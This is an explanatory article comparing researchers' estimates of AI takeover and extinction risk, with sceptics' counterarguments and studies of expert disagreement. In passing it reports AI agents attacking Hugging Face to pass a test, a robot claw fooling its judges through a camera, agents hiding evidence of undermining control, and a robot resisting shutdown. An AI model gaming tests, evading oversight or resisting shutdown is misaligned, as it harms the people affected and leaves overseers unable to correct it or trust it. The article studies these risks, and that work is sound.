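Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and stressed that this was his personal view. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and is worried about later systems that could improve themselves. His figure therefore does not contradict Anthropic's official risk ratings, which apply to its current models.

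Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave for losing control of AI. But that question had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment, whereas Hubinger was estimating the probability that everyone dies within ten years. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%.

Hubinger's estimate is high even among people who expect AI to take over. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has guessed that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction. If so, a 10% chance of extinction requires a 40% chance of takeover. Hubinger may think a takeover is more likely to cause extinction, or he may have used the word "all" less carefully in a short post than he would in a survey.

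Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon in a personal capacity. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that employees tended to be more concerned the more senior they were.

When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it chose to.

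### Christiano's estimates from 2023 to 2026

Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later ran safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His figures are unusually informative because he has published them repeatedly and explained what they cover. In 2023 he listed separate figures for the risk of dying and the risk of a bad future, because people kept confusing the two.

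| Outcome (Christiano, 2023) | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world | 22% |
| Most people die because of such a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons around the time of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Any of these, within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

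The second row is part of the first, so the total is 22% + 9% + 15% = 46%. By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. A journalist could have quoted 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his P(doom). He warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another without having learned anything new.

He also gave a 50% chance that AI systems built by people would take over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% in the world he expected. (The other 7 points of his 22% were for takeovers by AI that earlier AI had built.) So he disagreed with MIRI about more than the chances of a good policy response, since even with no precautions he had "very little idea" whether takeover would be a real problem.

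By September 2026 Christiano thought the danger might be very close. His statement gives two reasons. First, AI systems may soon do all of the research that improves AI. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary abilities within 18 months, while Christiano's own guess ranges from several months to several years. These systems would then build better AI researchers, and he thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade did. Second, reinforcement learning could lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. After the summer's incidents, he thinks this is more than a theoretical worry.

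Two months later he sounded more alarmed, opening a lecture series in Toronto on 9 November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he had in mind a world in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

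A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano's three-year estimates, 15% in September and about 50% more recently, are not directly comparable. The 15% took everything into account, including the chance that companies or governments slow down, whereas the 50% assumed that they do not. His one-year estimate may not have risen much either. In terms of ratios, 4% could be described as more like 10% than 1%, since it is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Some of the increase is probably real, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's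 view was affected by hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month.

The change since 2023 is much clearer. In 2023, he gave a 50% chance of takeover only for a world that took no precautions, and with no deadline. He now gives about the same chance of takeover within the next three years if companies carry on as fast as they can.

He also told Patel that companies should stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. If a company with weak security slowed down later because a model looked dangerous, a rival state could steal the model and carry on. He admitted that few people share this view.

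### Converting the figures to a yearly risk

These estimates cover anything from one year to the rest of the century. One way to compare them is to work out what constant yearly risk would produce each one. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − r)ⁿ. So if someone gives a total probability of P over n years,

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Hubinger's 10% in ten years is equivalent to about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). The safety leaders' 25% by 2100 covers 74 years and is equivalent to about 0.4% a year (1 − 0.75^(1/74)). Amodei's and MIRI's figures have no deadline, so they have no annual equivalent.

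| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders: 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 0.4% |
| Hinton: 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 0.5% |
| Hubinger: over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 1% |
| Christiano, September: 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 5% |
| Christiano, November: "more like" 10% | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

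Hubinger, Hinton and Christiano have all said 10%, but for different outcomes and for periods that differ by a factor of twenty. This suggests the number is partly a convention. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use a 10% P(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Christiano comes close to saying this when he calls his numbers a way to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

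The conversion corrects for the different periods, but it can mislead. Hubinger's 1% a year makes him look far more pessimistic than the safety leaders, because it would add up to 54% by 2100, more than twice their median. That total assumes the risk is the same every year, as it roughly is for a large asteroid strike, and nobody on this list thinks AI risk works this way. A superintelligence can't take over before it exists, and once it does, the outcome may be settled fairly quickly. Christiano wrote in 2023 that almost all of his probability of takeover fell within ten years of powerful AI.

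Suppose someone expects superintelligence in the early 2030s. She puts the risk at 2% up to the end of 2031, 20% spread evenly over the next ten years, and 4% over the rest of the century, when she expects people to have either learned to control the technology or stopped building it. Her total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.96, or about 25%, the same as the safety leaders' median. Her estimate for the period up to the end of 2036 is only 12%, because about half of the risk comes later. She could agree with both the survey and Hubinger, provided both refer to the same outcome.

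Christiano's September figures already include some increase in annual risk. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three years, it must average nearly 6% a year in the second and third.

### What insiders know

Hubinger, Marks and Christiano probably know more than outside forecasters about how fast AI is improving. On 28 August, for example, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released, which most forecasters could not have known at the time. The heads of AI companies also forecast AI progress fairly well in Todd's comparison.

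Insiders also know how well the safety work is going. If the head of alignment science at Anthropic writes that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is strong evidence that it has none. His 10% estimate is weaker evidence because it also depends on how governments would react, whether anyone could stop a hostile system and whether such a system would kill everyone, and he has no special knowledge of those things. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes such a number as an expert estimate because of the job title of the person giving it.

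Self-selection also makes agreement among Anthropic's employees weak evidence, since the founders set the company up largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers and it probably attracts people who already worry about them. Some selection works in the other direction, because people who become convinced that the work is too dangerous may leave, as Coxon did, and those who stay have a reason to believe that the odds are acceptable. This may partly explain why MIRI's estimate is so much higher than Amodei's.

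This problem affects changes of mind less, because the same person makes both estimates. Semafor describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He already worked on AI safety when he held that view, so his choice of career can't explain why he became more worried. He must have changed his mind because of something he learned, or heard from colleagues who were also becoming more worried.

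### The charge of marketing

Many people read Hubinger's post as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Anthropic was then weeks away from selling its shares to the public, at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. Critics also suspect that the large AI companies exaggerate the danger to invite regulation that smaller competitors could not afford to comply with.

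Coxon had anticipated this and insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that executives and senior researchers speak more mildly in public than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* supports him to some extent, since its reporters spoke with dozens of people at these companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. But conversations with reporters are not entirely private, and both accounts are hard to check.

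There are better reasons to doubt that marketing explains the high numbers. Christiano published his estimates in 2023, long before the share sale, and now asks companies to stop some of their most valuable research. MIRI gives the highest estimate and does not sell AI, though as a charity that warns of extinction, it does need to persuade donors. A company that wanted to attract investors would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

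The accusation fits the companies' own messages better than it fits these individuals. In its prospectus for investors, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because American law requires companies to disclose risks and a company that omits one may be sued. But Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards making AI safer, a claim that no law required and that is good for sales.

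A belief can also be both sincere and convenient. Someone who fears that a less careful company will build superintelligence first has a reason to raise money and build it faster, which is the reasoning Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff. Although such a person is not lying about the risk, they may be less willing than an outsider to conclude that it is too high to continue.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, 19 November. Investors may have taken the warning seriously and still bought, because a 1% yearly chance that everyone dies lowers the expected value of a share by about as much as a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, and buyers of technology shares often accept larger risks than that.

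## The case that the risk is small or cannot be given a number

Yann LeCun thinks AI is much less likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability well enough for a government to act on it. People who dismiss the high estimates often make both claims, but the two are hard to combine, because someone who thinks the probability is unknowable can't also know that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for both, though for separate reasons.

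### Intelligence without ambition

In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun argued that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because humans happen to have both. Social animals evolved that wish because rank brought them food and mates. AI systems have no such history, so LeCun expects them to seek dominance only if somebody designs them to.

He also doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence, and expects that any systems that do will work differently. In the design he proposed in 2022, a system predicts what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that scores best on objectives that its designers set and that learning can't change. Safety limits are additional objectives, so a kitchen robot could have a heavy penalty for swinging a knife near people and would plan its movements to avoid that penalty.

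In a public exchange in 2019, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. He said this would be true even if nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out a term in the robot's objective to prevent this.

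LeCun seems right that ambition is not part of intelligence, but instrumental convergence does not require it to be. The goal of passing a test was enough to lead agents to attack Hugging Face. Fixed objectives help only if the designers choose the right ones. A penalty for swinging a knife near people applies only when the sensors detect people, and the robotic claw that fooled its judges through a camera exploited a similar gap between what happened and what was observed. Companies are also not selling LeCun's design, so if he is wrong about language models, agents built on them could become very capable without his fixed limits.

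His comparison with nuclear war, which Scribner reports, does not imply a tiny number either. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at about 4%, and a tenth of that would still be 0.4%.

### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, individuals try the products, and organisations eventually rearrange themselves around the technology, which is the slowest stage. When factories adopted electricity, owners first put a generator where the steam engine had been, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity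 let them place machines wherever the work required, and to change how they trained and hired people.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

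Current AI agents are also unreliable. Narayanan and his colleagues found that agents' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but much less useful if it might fail at any of them.

If adoption is this slow, people have years to notice faults and correct them by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan also expects that people using AI tools can stay ahead of AI systems acting alone. He would not let AI own and run companies, because he thinks a future in which machines hire and fire people would be a disaster for democracy even if the machines were aligned.

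*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that the most eager adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A hospital must decide to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the group thinks they mostly did so without going through their institutions. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters, and an AI company faces hardly any obstacle to using its own latest model.

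This reply is strong, and a concession by the other side strengthens it. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their argument from slow adoption concerns jobs rather than attacks, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A misaligned agent need not wait either. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test at OpenAI, not from a product that an organisation had adopted.

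Slow adoption makes it less likely that people will hand over power grids, banks and armies to AI before they understand the risks. But Narayanan describes keeping control as a political struggle that people have no guarantee of winning, so his optimism is partly a hope about what they will do. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

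### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Narayanan says that his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that self-improvement can go very far. He argues against the view that AI able to design better AI would set off an accelerating process that leaves machines many times more intelligent than people. In one model of this process by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence takes seven and a half months to double, but by the end of the eighteenth month it has passed a thousand times its starting level and is approaching infinity.

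Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further gains. Suppose that AI does the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I, and that difficulty rises as Iᵏ. Then, with c as a constant,

dI/dt = c × I / Iᵏ = c × I¹⁻ᵏ.

If k is zero, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If k is negative, so that improvements become easier, intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If k is positive, the percentage growth rate falls as the system becomes more intelligent.

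Thorstad's reasons support a positive k. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can also hold up the rest. If nine tenths of the work became instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Chip makers are running into limits set by heat and the size of atoms. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model that projected the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

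These are good reasons to reject Bostrom's curve, but a catastrophe does not require infinite intelligence. A tenfold speed-up that lasted a year would fit ten years of progress into one. Thorstad accepts that falling returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only modestly beyond present knowledge. Carlsmith's argument requires agents that are better than the best people at something like hacking, not agents a thousand times more intelligent.

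One of Thorstad's examples is also less reassuring than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, but the industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips about every two years by spending far more on research. A company that can run thousands of copies of an AI that does research well might also make up for falling productivity with more research, for as long as it can get enough chips and electricity.

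### What the tests of 2026 found

When Thorstad wrote, there was little direct evidence about AI doing AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised chips. The original authors graded the agent's papers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

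The agents did all the engineering without help, although nine of eleven people surveyed for the study had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. They failed because of poor judgement. They started from sensible hypotheses but tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Dozens of rounds of automatic review produced no recommendation to accept, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

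Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

Tests with checkable answers show more dramatic progress. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, models would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine months.

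METR also found that AI models showed weak judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

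Earlier that month, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is the most direct evidence so far against Thorstad's argument. But outsiders can't check the assessment properly because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

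Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that there is no scale for such comparisons. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but AI ability has no such constant unit. The objection applies to both sides, to Thorstad's linear gains in chess ratings as much as to METR's doubled pace.

The test results are compatible, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. The dispute is about how much of AI research can be checked this way. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient but not more creative. Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster AI research may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested. If a company can find most improvements by running thousands of checkable experiments, it could still find them using agents with poor judgement, though the search would be wasteful.

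### Which sceptics have changed their minds

In July, Narayanan used a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to illustrate how far AI creativity lags behind human creativity. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The main reason he gave for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

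The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone who accepted that estimate and thought such an explosion had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe would get a 2% risk from that possibility alone. So a late median date is compatible with a risk that most people would not call small.

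Narayanan has kept his framework, though he now takes seriously the possibility that a company will soon build AI that builds its own successor. He denies that superintelligence or mass unemployment would follow automatically. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he had said he would revise his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Judging by his July talk, he doesn't seem to think this has happened, since he still considers general-purpose agents too unreliable to automate high-stakes work.

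He and Kapoor have also discouraged people from treating disappointing models as evidence for their view. Their 2025 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that anyone won over by GPT-5's poor reception may have misunderstood the thesis. This is consistent, but it also means that an impressive new model is hardly evidence against them. Like MIRI's argument, theirs is hard to test before the changes it describes have happened.

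LeCun does not appear to have changed his view. Thorstad was still sceptical in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, but that was before the incidents and measurements of 2026.

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, that he doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still considers it reckless to run agents for days with hacking tools, few safeguards and no supervision, and he wants companies to stop developing them. His demand is stricter than those of some people who put the risk of extinction at 10%.

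### Whether anyone can justify a number

The claim that the risk cannot be given a number does not depend on how fast AI is advancing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a government relying on a probability must therefore be able to explain where the number came from. They consider the possible explanations and find none that works for AI.

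One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do. Statisticians call such a set of events a reference class. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Forecasters can also derive a probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture. Nobody has found a similar law that relates the frequency of small AI failures, such as the incidents of 2026, to that of large ones, and AI systems change every few months, which makes extrapolation harder.

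Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, even a long one, is very little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If each forecasts a different set of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score under a common scoring rule.

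That figure is so large mainly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck hides the small difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,100 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. The conclusion still holds, because even 1,100 is far more than the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. A forecaster who passed such a test on elections and wars might still be bad at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

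Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and concern about extinction is common among forecasters. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the numbers might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. That principle can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low, though it may be a fair way to decide who must justify a law.

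### Deciding without a number

Governments have to decide anyway, and a decision not to act also depends on a view of the risk. Suppose a safety rule would do as much harm to society as 100,000 deaths, and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth of whatever that chance is. If p is the chance without the rule, the rule is expected to save p × 0.1 × 800 million lives. This is more than it costs if

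p > 100,000 / (0.1 × 800 million) = 0.125%.

A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if p were below 0.125%, even if no one writes the number down. Writing it down lets critics question it. It also makes officials' task easier, because they need only judge whether p is above or below 0.125%, not whether it is 3% or 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the rule might not reduce the risk, since they think restrictions on AI development are more likely to increase it. But one reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would make it worse. The same reader accepted their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if the risk is high.

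Another reader raised a problem that the calculation above leaves out. The risk from an asteroid is well defined if humans do nothing, but if humans did nothing there would be no AI. Companies also make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making them useful, so nobody can say exactly what p would be "without" safety work. An official can still compare the risk with a particular rule to the risk without it, but a published P(doom) is usually neither of these.

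The argument against the probabilities shows that a survey's median should not be treated as a measurement or used alone to justify a costly restriction. It does not support any particular policy, including leaving AI development unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how little a number can convey by itself. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, but they would accept that description only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

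Kapoor and Narayanan instead recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that safety does not depend on keeping dangerous AI out of everyone's hands. They point out that controls on nuclear weapons could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rival countries can catch up within months. They accept milder measures, such as testing models before release to give defenders time to prepare. Better defences would help against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but much less against a system that can out-plan the defenders, which is what most worries people with high estimates.

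### Distraction from present harms

Some critics object to talk of extinction regardless of its probability. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that such talk distracts from harms we can already observe, and Thorstad would rather people worked on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

The evidence on public opinion is mostly against this objection. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read. AI researchers also seem able to worry about both, judging by their answers to AI Impacts' 2023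 survey.

These results concern what people worry about, and worry may not be limited in the way that legislators' time and donors' money are. Thorstad reports that belief in runaway self-improvement helped to shift charitable giving within effective altruism from global health towards preventing existential catastrophe. Some spending on AI safety also reduces present harms, for example when a company learns to detect AI agents that break into other people's servers. But a donor who pays for research on controlling superintelligence can't spend the same money on malaria nets.

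## Studies of why experts disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed about the risk of catastrophe from AI. Half thought the risk was tiny and half thought it was large. At the end, the typical worried participant's estimate was still more than 150 times the typical sceptic's. Three later studies looked at what experts have read, which experts take part in surveys, and where researchers work.

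### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed up the 2022 tournament, where the two sides had also failed to persuade each other. The institute picked eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped find eleven worried participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well.

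The two sides debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's view, and together they looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31.

"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than usual. It covered only human extinction and cases where the population stayed below one million, or yearly output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. It therefore excluded a world in which AI systems ruled over eight billion people.

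| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave politics as their reason, rather than the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which the definition of existential catastrophe excludes unless humanity also collapses.

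### Whether they understood each other

At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants to name the three best arguments on each side. They did so because, after the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never taken in the case for worrying, or that the worried experts had talked only to one another. The lists matched well, and each side could state the other's main arguments, most of them familiar from the tournament. The worried participants could also explain the objection that the case for extinction relies more on theory than on evidence.

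Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to engage, calling it "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without understanding why they are persuasive, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. But more time and better moderation were the obvious remedies for poor engagement, and they moved the sceptics' median by only 0.02 percentage points.

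### Looking for a question that would settle it

The two sides may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, their estimates would converge as events proved one side right. Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for events that might occur by 2030 and turned more than thirty into forecasting questions. For each event, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did.

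A question is useful if its answer is uncertain and would move the estimate a long way. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. The event would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its failure to happen would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates must average out to the one she has now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

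If they did not, she would already have a reason to change it. To measure how far an answer would move someone from probability p to probability q, the team used a standard formula from information theory:

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

They calculated D for each possible answer, weighted the results by how likely each answer was, and compared the total with what the participant would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The invented event above scores about 5%. The best question on the list for the typical worried participant also scored about 5%, and the best for the typical sceptic scored about 10%.

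The question most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, or a similar testing organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer should reduce their disagreement of 23 percentage points by about 5%, or roughly one point. The gap narrows if METR does not find these abilities, because the worried participant then lowers their estimate. If METR does find them, the gap will widen to about 30 points.

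So short-run expectations seem to explain little of the disagreement, but the method was always likely to give that result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Such a person cannot expect any single question to change their estimate much. Several surprises together might change a sceptic's estimate much more, but the institute did not ask about combinations.

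People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. After about ten minutes on the question, the worried participants gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe if two AI disasters of increasing size happened. After about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%. They mostly said that particular government policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet one of them cut an estimate from 60% to 30% during the project because of political attention.

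### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups were much closer on other questions about the future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried participants 88%, that AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

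| Median probability | Sceptics | Worried participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of them within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the agreement to both the longer period and the wider set of outcomes. The wider set seems to matter more, since it alone reduces the ratio from 167 to about 5 in forecasts to 2100. The sceptics did not expect AI to go smoothly, and several found their own figures alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The near-agreement over a thousand years is less convincing, because nobody knows how to forecast that far ahead, and 30% and 40% may both mean "quite possibly".

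The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said this would never happen. The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but displacement much later because they thought the last few per cent of tasks would take a long time to automate, as they have for self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group.

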